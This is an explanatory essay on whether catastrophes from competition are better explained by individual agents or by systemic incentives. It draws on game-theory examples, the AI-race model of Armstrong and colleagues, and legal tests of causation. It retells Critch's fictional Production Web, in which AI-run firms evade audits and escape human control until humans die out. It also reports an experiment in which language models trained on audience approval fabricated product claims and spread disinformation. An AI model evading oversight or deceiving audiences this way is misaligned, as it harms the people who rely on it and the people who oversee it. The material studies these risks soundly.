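# Individual and systemic explanations of catastrophes produced by competition

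## Two explanations of the same catastrophe

Competition between firms, states or other rivals sometimes ends in disaster for the competitors and for people who never took part, as when a fishery collapses or an arms race turns into a war. An individual explanation of such a disaster cites the choices of identifiable agents, whether a few culprits or many contributors. A systemic explanation cites the incentives, rules or selection pressures under which agents act, whoever those agents are. Selection pressures are conditions that lead some agents to survive, grow or be imitated more than others. Someone who believes an individual explanation usually wants to stop, persuade or replace somebody, while someone who believes a systemic one wants to change the conditions under which everybody competes.

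Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two explanations in a March 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" scenarios contain several AI-equipped powers instead of one.) His main example is a fictional story called the Production Web.

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies build it into software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry, and the most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years they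 need nothing from outside the group. The staff leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become cheap and plentiful. Regulators who try to audit the companies find no paper trail, because the companies have moved to purely digital currencies. Lawyers cannot make a case for harm either, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, gradually run out.

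Nobody in the story wants this, and the companies' boards are worried. Critch also retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating instead of falling out of use, and the ending stays the same. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. The story is invented, so it is little evidence of how likely such an ending is. It is useful because Critch stipulates every fact, so two readers can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the explanation.

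Critch explains the catastrophe in two ways. In the agent-focused attribution, humanity was destroyed by the combined behaviour of many agents, "no one of which was primarily causally responsible", though each played a significant part. In the agent-agnostic attribution, competitive pressure to increase production set off processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world and eventually from existing. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology as descriptions of one human body, and does not ask the reader to choose between them.

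### Culprits, contributors and process

Critch's agent-focused attribution is not an accusation against anyone in particular, though the term sounds like one. People arguing about individuals and systems tend to confuse three positions, two of which are individual explanations.

One explanation is that a few culprits caused the catastrophe. Critch and Russell (2023) begin the decision tree in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the harms that AI could do to whole societies, by asking whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, the harm falls into one of five types, which range from an invention with a bigger effect than its makers expected, through wilful indifference, to weapons built by states. They place the Production Web, which they retell, on the other branch, under "diffusion of responsibility". Their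 real-world example for that branch is the "flash crash" of 2010, when the trading algorithms of many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes.

Another position is that many people caused the catastrophe together. The philosophical paper *Being implicated* defines a collective harm as one that the conduct of several people explains but the conduct of any one of them does not. In its example, an earthquake brings down a house and a beam pins a man to the floor. Three passersby, unaware of each other, hear him calling and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could neither have lifted it nor fetched the others. The indifference of all three therefore explains his death, while the indifference of any one does not. This explanation still refers only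 to people and what they failed to do.

The companies of the Production Web look more like a crowd than like an organization that counts as an agent in its own right. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* separates two meanings of collective responsibility: the individuals in a set may each bear some, or a collective agent such as an organization may bear it as a body. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that only the first meaning applies to a random collection of people who merely fail to act, because no relationship between them creates a further entity to hold responsible. Unlike the passersby, the companies trade with each other, but they have no common board or decision procedure.

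The remaining position, Critch's agent-agnostic attribution, is that the process caused the catastrophe. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the concept, explained in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" applies where roles, such as those of producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. He would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator and whether unions exist, all of which an investigator could answer without identifying any particular firm.

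The contributors position and the process position are easy to confuse because neither has a villain, but they differ on why so many agents did the same thing. The contributors position fits the three passersby, who each happened to care too little. If three kinder people had been on that street, the man would have lived. In Critch and Russell's version of the Production Web, by contrast, some companies insist on keeping human workers and quickly fall behind their fully automated competitors. The process position therefore makes the additional claim that the situation would have produced other contributors if these had refused. That claim can be false, and many similar bad decisions are not evidence for it until somebody shows what would have happened to the agents who decided differently.

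### What counts as an individual

An agent is anything that the explanation treats as making choices, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. A competitive process is a repeated interaction in which agents that give up some other value for an advantage gain on those that do not. In the Production Web, the advantage is speed and low cost, and the value given up is human control. An externality is a cost that an agent's choice imposes on others. A company that hands its management to software keeps the savings, while all of humanity shares the loss of control. If the company had to bear that loss alone, it might well keep its human managers.

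The definition of an agent doesn't specify a size, so what counts as "individual" depends on the level of analysis. A firm is one agent among many in a market, but to the people who work there it is a system, with rules, career ladders and rewards that existed before they arrived. Critch notes in an aside that a process could itself be treated as an agent running on "host agents" if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of them. He advises against reading his essay that way, but the description fits an ordinary company fairly well, because when an employee resigns, someone else takes the post and the work continues.

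People who disagree about whether individuals or "the system" caused a catastrophe may be explaining it at different levels. In early 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. The crash can be explained by the engineers' decision or by the company incentives that shaped it. The chief executive who set those incentives was also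 an individual agent, and he was reacting to a market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list both the career pressure inside the firm and the market pressure outside it.

The case is also a reason not to use "systemic" as the name of a kind of event. Writers on AI often use the word, or its near-synonym "structural", as such a name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse by humans, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that no single actor intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on artificial general intelligence, defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave time for counteracting them. It excludes these risks from its scope. But absence of intention is a poor test, because the three passersby did not intend a death and no structure made them walk on.

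*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, offers a better view, in which structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk, but not what share of all AI risk is structural. One can then trace the Uber crash to both a careless decision and a bad incentive without having to put it in a single category.

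### Cause, blame and prevention

What caused an outcome, who is to blame for it, and what would prevent the next one are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could reasonably have done. A reader of the *Clarifications* post objected to its description of the Uber crash as partly an accident. The reader argued that the engineers must have realized the car would be less safe and had put looking good first, perhaps out of fear for their livelihoods. The same discussion contains a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Where the engineers fall on that scale affects how harshly to judge them, but it doesn't change the causal explanation, because the brake was off either way.

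People can also deserve blame when their individual contributions explain nothing. In *Being implicated*, each passerby seems a fitting target of indignation over the man's death, although no single passerby's indifference explains it. *Taxing Meat* takes the same view of antibiotic resistance, where one person's effect is too small to perceive. It argues that contributors are partly blameworthy for contributing and also owe a fair share of the effort to prevent the outcome or make up for it. It grounds both the backward-looking blame and the forward-looking duty in fairness, regardless of the measurable effect of any single act. Someone who thinks that a process caused a catastrophe may therefore still blame everyone who took part.

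Everyday words for catastrophes can carry judgments about blame. In a comment under the 2023 post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "accident" tends to imply blame when people are talking about a company's product. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. If he is right about these connotations, a firm under investigation has a motive to prefer systemic explanations whether or not they are true, and its critics have a motive to resist them.

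Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the two outlooks differ mainly in how they approach prevention. Someone who focuses on agency expects the danger to drop if one actor changes, for example if a malicious person is restrained or an engineer is more careful. Someone who focuses on structure assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Critch likewise derives a remedy from each of his attributions. From the agent-focused view, he suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against the marginalization and extinction of humans, and from the agent-agnostic view, lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways of interacting. He thinks both are valuable but admits that nobody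 has yet worked out what a "tolerable level" is.

The people best placed to intervene may also be people who did nothing wrong. A legislature that had no part in the Uber crash could still make another less likely by changing who pays for such crashes. The 272 AI risk experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered this sort of problem. They put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17 percent under business as usual.

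### "Who perpetuates it?"

Critch mentions that his descriptions of the Production Web reminded more than one of his peers of an older essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for prisons, factories, armies and much else. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He does not believe Moloch exists, but he finds the name useful because treating the system as an agent makes it clear how far it is from being one.

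Alexander sees the competitive process defined above behind his examples: a chance arises to gain an edge by sacrificing some other value, those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. He distinguishes this from the complaint that capitalists are greedy. Sometimes they are, he writes, but at other times the competition is so intense that a kinder owner would only lose the business to a harsher one. So even Alexander has to decide case by case whether to blame a culprit or the process. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, agrees with him that many of the world's problems come from how people respond to incentives. Its author also thinks that progress is possible if people try hard enough, and contrasts that belief with the conservative view of human nature.

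Alexander's question is hard to answer because "who" can mean who causes the catastrophe, who is to blame or who could stop it. His thought experiment shows that these questions can have different answers. In it, a country has two rules: every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates the rules but helps to keep them in force. They all cause the suffering, yet it seems harsh to blame people who obey under threat of death. An outsider can easily see that everyone should stop on the same day, but if one citizen stopped alone, neighbours who hate the rules just as much would kill them.

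## How competition produces outcomes that nobody wants

In Alexander's country of electric shocks, people take part in something they hate because their neighbours would kill them if they refused. Competing firms seldom face such a threat, but they can still end up doing what none of them wants. They may calculate that it is profitable (incentives), they may be the ones left in business after others have failed (selection), or they may copy a rival that seems to be doing well (imitation). These mechanisms mostly operate together in real markets, but incentives only affect firms that work out what is good for them, whereas selection can change an industry even if no firm does so.

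### Ten firms deciding whether to speed

Suppose ten firms sell similar products, and each has to decide whether to speed, meaning to release its next product before finishing the safety tests. Each firm that speeds raises its own payoff by 3, but it also damages public trust in the industry, which lowers the payoff of all ten firms, including its own, by 1. If six or more firms speed, a catastrophe follows.

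If we leave out the catastrophe for now, a firm that speeds gains 3 and bears only 1 of the damage it does, so it ends up 2 better off than if it had held back, however many of the others speed. All ten firms therefore speed. Each gains 3 and loses 10, which leaves it 7 worse off than if nobody had sped. This can happen without anyone being malicious or badly informed. A manager may foresee the loss of 7, but if her firm alone held back, it would lose 9 instead.

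Nintil quotes a story by Alexander that has the same structure. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then one owner disconnects his filter and earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and disconnect theirs. They sign a pact to use filters, somebody breaks it, and the lake fills with waste again.

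The catastrophe makes the ten-firm example less predictable. The table shows what one firm gets, depending on how many of the other nine speed.

| Other firms speeding | If it holds back | If it speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −3, and the catastrophe |
| 9 | −9, and the catastrophe | −7, and the catastrophe |

A firm's choice decides whether the catastrophe happens only when exactly five others are speeding. If the catastrophe would cost the firm more than 2, it should then hold back. The five that are already speeding have no reason to stop, since each would lose 2 by doing so. Five firms speeding and five holding back is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. All ten speeding is another one. When nine rivals are speeding, the catastrophe is coming anyway, and a firm that stops only gives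 up 2. (That no firm could have averted the catastrophe alone also makes it hard to divide responsibility among them.)

So the same firms with the same payoffs can end in catastrophe or stop just short of it, depending largely on what they expect of each other. A firm that is unsure how many rivals are speeding should hold back only if the cost of the catastrophe to that firm, multiplied by the probability that exactly five others are speeding, is more than 2. If the catastrophe would cost it 20, that probability has to be above 10 percent. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders and costs each firm less than 2, the safer equilibrium disappears and all ten speed.

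The five-firm equilibrium is also unfair. The firms that speed lose 2 each and the firms that hold back lose 5 each, so every firm would prefer that others hold back. But it is far better than all ten firms speeding. If all ten are speeding, five of them could bring it about by stopping together, and even those five would gain. None of them can do it alone unless something changes the payoffs, such as a tax of more than 2 on speeding.

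### Firms that survive and firms that copy

The managers in this example calculate well, but *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Armen Alchian (1950), showed that much of the usual economic analysis would hold even if they did not. Economists commonly assumed that firms maximize profits. Alchian thought maximizing profits made little sense as a guide to action under uncertainty, because each possible decision has a range of possible results and the firm cannot know which one it will get. Firms that end up making a profit survive, whether through foresight or luck, and firms that make losses disappear.

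He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while only the people on that road are still travelling, and an onlooker might credit them with good planning. If somebody moved the petrol to a different road, different travellers would get through, although none had changed course.

He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. The industry may still come to use less labour per unit of capital, because firms that happened to need less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The prediction is about the population of firms, so it can come true without any single firm changing. An investigator who only asked managers about their motives would miss the cause.

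Selection can upset an arrangement that incentives would keep in place. Suppose each of the ten firms earns an ordinary profit of 4 before any effects of speeding, and five speed while five hold back. The firms that speed make 2. The careful firms lose 1 and eventually close, even though holding back was their best choice. If a newcomer that resembles the survivors replaces one careful firm, six firms are speeding, which is enough to cause the catastrophe.

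Selection can even spread behaviour that lowers a firm's own profit. Speeding gains a firm 3 but causes damage that costs the firm and its careful rival 1 each, so the firm's profit rises by 2 and it ends up 3 ahead of the rival. If speeding gained only 0.5, a firm that calculated its profit would not speed, because it would lose 0.5 on balance. A firm that sped anyway would still end up 0.5 ahead of every careful rival, and it would outlast them in a market where only the most profitable firms survive.

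Alchian argues that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". This is a weaker claim than the idea that competition forces firms to be as ruthless as possible. If nobody in the industry has ever tried speeding, there are no speeding firms to survive. Later economists have often wanted the article to support more than this. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists celebrate it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the idea that firms maximize.

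Alchian also describes how managers who cannot tell which decision is best look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. He thinks this is where conventional mark-ups, "orthodox" accounting ratios and "proper" advertising budgets come from. Copying is safe for the manager, who can be forgiven for failing by the usual method but not for failing with an experiment. Because people copy imperfectly, they sometimes discover something new that others copy in turn.

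Imitation can spread speeding much faster than bankruptcies can. Suppose three of the ten firms speed. They break even and the careful firms lose 3, so a careful firm that copies the leaders starts to speed. The four that speed then lose 1 each and the other six lose 4. The firm that switched is 2 better off, and the other nine are each 1 worse off. The gap is still 3, so speeding looks as good as before. A firm that calculated would stop when five others were speeding, but a firm that copies gets no warning, because none of those five has yet suffered a catastrophe.

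### A race with one winner

In the ten-firm example, every firm that speeds up gains something. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a harsher competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's precautions matter.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks that losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability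 decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk therefore rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as capability matters more.

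Armstrong and his coauthors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *µ* to 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
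| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is usually more dangerous when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own. If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on how far the best team is ahead of the next. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader can discourage this only by lowering its own safety until overtaking is not worth the risk. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 has to lower its safety to 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, but they seldom win. If enmity is low and capability counts for little, however, sharing everything can be safer. And when capability counts for a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to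 win.

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that less safety always means more speed, and they don't model how teams might reach the equilibrium or agree to avoid it. The model is more useful for separating the danger that comes from the situation, through the number of teams and the value of *µ*, from the danger that comes from enmity, or how the teams feel about each other. Two teams with an enmity of 1 face no risk in the top-information-free case, while five such teams face a risk of 60 percent. Halving the enmity among those five would cut the risk to 20 percent, so the risk depends partly on the character of the competitors.

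### Language models tuned to please an audience

Firms and AI teams are hard to experiment on. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) experimented instead on language models that competed for customers, votes and attention. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

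For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text. Twenty readers with different biographies, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model further on the majority's choice and discarded the other version. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and nobody set out to reward lying, but the training kept whatever happened to work, as with Alchian's travellers.

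The training made the models somewhat more persuasive. They won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions, depending on the model, the task and the training method. El and Zou also used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check for misrepresentation in the sales pitches, populism and disinformation in the campaign statements, and disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with readers' comments, the model claimed that the case was silicone, which was not in the product description.

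The size of the effect is easy to overstate. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is also a relative increase. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of the total, or about three more in every thousand. The most dramatic result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though Llama also became more popular with the readers.

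Another reason for doubt is that training raised the rate of misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.9 percent to 1.3 or 1.4 percent, but improved their success by only about half a percentage point at most. With so little improvement, the extra deception can't have been necessary for greater success. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so it is difficult to tell how much of the change comes from the readers' preferences and how much would have come from any further training on the model's own writing.

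The audience in the experiment was simulated, but El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real, at least for that model and task. The test didn't measure whether people would keep buying from a seller who misled them, and El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. When they repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, income and other demographics instead of biographies, the models became at least as persuasive on average. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, by 18 and 19 percent, but the average change in election disinformation was zero and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

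The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that keeping the drafts an audience prefers can make a model more deceptive without anybody intending it. It is much weaker evidence about markets, because the competition was only between drafts. No rival seller pointed out a false claim, and no customer returned a watch case after finding that it wasn't silicone.

### How much slack competitors have

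Alexander's pessimism depends on competition being so intense that any firm that spends money on anything but winning goes under. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, replies that the world isn't like that. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, poisons don't keep turning up in coffee, and local governments pass rules that businesses dislike all the time. He thinks good things are protected by slack, which is room to do something other than the most competitive thing and still survive.

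Mowshowitz sets out the logic in a companion essay, *Perfect Competition*. Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no costs of trading or moving goods. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and no producer can afford to spend money on anything else. Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality on which firms compete, but he argues that actual competition must be imperfect because plenty of other good things still exist. He adds that a system without slack tends not to last, because people stop maintaining infrastructure and raising children, and the system collapses at the next shock.

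Mowshowitz's list of disasters that have not happened is less conclusive than it looks. Coffee may be free of poison because growers feel little pressure to cut costs, or because they feel a great deal but inspectors and courts restrain them. Alexander could accept the second explanation, since he names coordination as a way out. Mowshowitz also makes large concessions. He accepts that many systems drift towards perfect competition if nothing changes, and he doesn't expect slack to save anyone from artificial general intelligence or another very strong optimizer. He also describes something worse than perfect competition, in which firms have paid to enter a market hoping for later profits and now can neither break even nor leave. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines, and the ten firms that lose 7 each are in a similar position.

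He thinks that expecting perfect competition often causes it. In the ten-firm example, a firm that believes at least six rivals will speed, whatever it does, has good reason to speed too. If all ten firms believe this, they will all speed, and their belief will turn out to be correct.

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, puts more weight on people than on market structure. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, he expects a family to admit over dinner that they all hate the rules, because they trust each other not to carry out the punishment. They would then talk to their friends, and eventually the system would collapse. Business rivals can also reach agreements. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing fiercely in early 2000 when they agreed to merge, partly because they feared a financial crash would ruin both. Ricón also points out that most real dilemmas recur, which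 gives people a reason to cooperate.

Arithmetic supports him on that last point. Suppose the ten firms face the same choice every year, can see which firms have sped, and will all speed forever once one does. The first firm to speed gains 2 that year and loses 7 in every later year, even if the catastrophe never happens. It therefore does better by holding back if it values each year's profit at more than two ninths of the previous year's. But the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent if speeding is hard to detect.

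Ricón underestimates how much kindness it would take. He suggests that Alexander assumes people are 100 percent selfish, and that 95 percent would be enough to change the outcome. A firm gains 2 by speeding, while its nine rivals lose 9 in total, so a manager would hold back only if she counted a rival's loss at more than two ninths of her own, or about 22 percent. Counting it at 5 percent would be enough only if more than forty others each lost 1. A little concern for outsiders therefore has the most effect where the harm is widespread.

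Economists can measure some of the slack in ordinary markets. Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, but they should be about equally productive if competition quickly eliminated every firm that fell behind. Chad Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, compares plants within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as the making of saw blades. The plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In a longer survey, Syverson puts the average ratio at 1.92 and calls such differences enormous and persistent.

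Later work supports this. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) found that the productivity gap between American shops at the bottom and in the middle of the range widened between 1987 and 2017. The exact size of such gaps is uncertain. *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) compared the cleaned census data that researchers normally use with the plants' original reports, and found substantially more variation in the original reports. Some of that variation probably comes from mistakes in filling in forms, but cleaning the data could also remove real differences.

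If a plant can stay open while needing almost twice its rival's inputs, firms in its market can survive some extra costs. This counts against the strongest version of the selection argument, and it also suggests that firms are slow to copy each other or bad at it. It is weaker evidence that any particular firm has room to be careful, because the least efficient plants may already be bearing all the extra costs they can. It also doesn't apply to a race with a single prize, such as Armstrong's model, where even the second-best team gets nothing from its own work.

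Slack also does not remove the incentive to speed. If the ten firms ordinarily make a profit of 10 instead of 4, and four of them speed, a careful firm makes 6 instead of 0, but it could make 8 by speeding. Managers who choose to speed for the extra profit can no longer say that the firm would have gone under otherwise.

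## Tracing a catastrophe to identifiable agents

A manager who rushed when they could have been careful without serious loss is an obvious suspect after a catastrophe. But when ten managers did this, it is hard to say which of them caused the catastrophe, even if everyone knows exactly what each one did.

Courts often begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the catastrophe happens if at least six of the ten firms speed. If exactly six speed, each is a but-for cause, because five would not have been enough. But no firm is a but-for cause if all ten speed, because the other nine would have been enough. Under this test, nobody seems to have caused the catastrophe in the second case, even though four more firms misbehaved.

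### Degrees of responsibility

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. Any six speeding firms are sufficient for the catastrophe but five are not, so each firm in a set of six is necessary to that set. Every speeding firm belongs to some such set, so all ten are causes. A firm that held back is not a cause, because it is not necessary to any sufficient set.

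This test only gives a yes or a no, so the answer for a firm is the same whether it was one of six or one of a thousand. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a way to measure the difference. They start with an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of the six could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the winner gets all eleven, no single voter could have, and each seems less responsible for the victory, although each is still a cause of it.

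They build on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would have depended on the act had some other facts been different. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In the unanimous election, five other voters have to switch sides before one voter's choice matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When all ten firms speed, four others have to stop before one firm becomes decisive, so each firm's degree is 1/5.

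| Firms speeding | But-for causes | NESS causes | Degree of responsibility of each speeding firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 7 | 1/2 |
| 8 | none | 8 | 1/3 |
| 9 | none | 9 | 1/4 |
| 10 | none | 10 | 1/5 |

These degrees measure how far each firm was from being able to prevent the catastrophe by itself. They are not shares of the harm, since they add up to 6 when six firms speed and to 2 when ten do. A court that wanted to use them to divide the damages would have to rescale them, and because the firms in this example are all alike, it would end up dividing the damages equally.

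Chockler and Halpern suggest an engineering use for the same number. If no part of a machine has a high degree of responsibility for keeping it running, the machine can lose several parts and still work. Engineers want that redundancy, but it makes a catastrophe harder to prevent. A degree of 1/5 means that any four firms could withdraw and the catastrophe would still happen, even if nobody replaced them.

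People seem to judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure was a better predictor of how much responsibility people assigned to each member than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far the member's count was from the right answer. These experiments are evidence of how people assign responsibility, which they may do badly.

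The measure also depends heavily on how the analyst models the event. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, which therefore fails the but-for test. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy both count as causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy does. Even then, her degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst considers a case in which Billy throws perfectly but still misses.

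An investigator of the ten firms could easily make the cruder kind of model. If six firms sped in spring, the catastrophe happened in summer, and the other four firms sped in autumn, those four did not contribute to it. But annual records would show only that all ten firms sped that year.

Tracing a catastrophe to identifiable agents does not establish who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected beforehand. They deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of both definitions.

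### Harms that add up

The catastrophe in the ten-firm example has a threshold, but each firm that speeds reduces public trust whatever the others do. This loss of trust does 1 unit of damage to each of the ten firms, or 10 in total. The speeding firm is therefore a but-for cause of those 10 units, even when it is not a but-for cause of the catastrophe.

One event can involve both kinds of harm. In the example of the thousand fish farms, every farm makes the lake a little dirtier, and at some point the water might become undrinkable. The owner of one farm could then be a but-for cause of some of the dirt but not of the water becoming undrinkable. It helps to specify which harm "the disaster" refers to before arguing about who caused it.

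Each tonne of carbon dioxide makes the world slightly warmer, and these effects mostly add up, so researchers have been able to trace part of global warming to named companies. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, Heede (2013) examined production records from 90 oil, gas, coal and cement producers, with some records going back to 1854. He calculated emissions mainly from the carbon in the fuel they sold, and added smaller sources such as cement manufacture, flaring and leaked methane. These totalled 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 63 percent of the world's industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane between 1751 and 2010. According to the summary on Climate Attribution, an online collection of such research, half of these emissions had occurred since 1986.

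The number 90 results from Heede's choice of cut-off, and is not a finding about who runs the world's energy supply. In the *Supplementary materials* (2013), he explains that he included producers responsible for at least 8 million tonnes of carbon a year because this gave him a manageable list that left out thousands of smaller companies. A lower cut-off would have added names and raised the percentage.

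Later editions of his database show how much the unit of counting matters. The launch report from Carbon Majors (2024) traced 72 percent of historical fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide to 122 producers. The Carbon Majors update for 2023 lists 180 producers but traces only 69 percent to them. It splits the coal output of China, Russia and several other countries among individual companies, where earlier editions used national totals. This change probably explains why the list grew while the share shrank, since some of the coal must have come from mines too small to list.

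### From a company's emissions to heat damage

A tally of emissions doesn't show what harm they did. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, tried to apply the but-for test to every step from a company to the people its emissions hurt. They used a simple climate model to simulate actual warming, then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference between the two runs is that company's contribution. For Chevron it was about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

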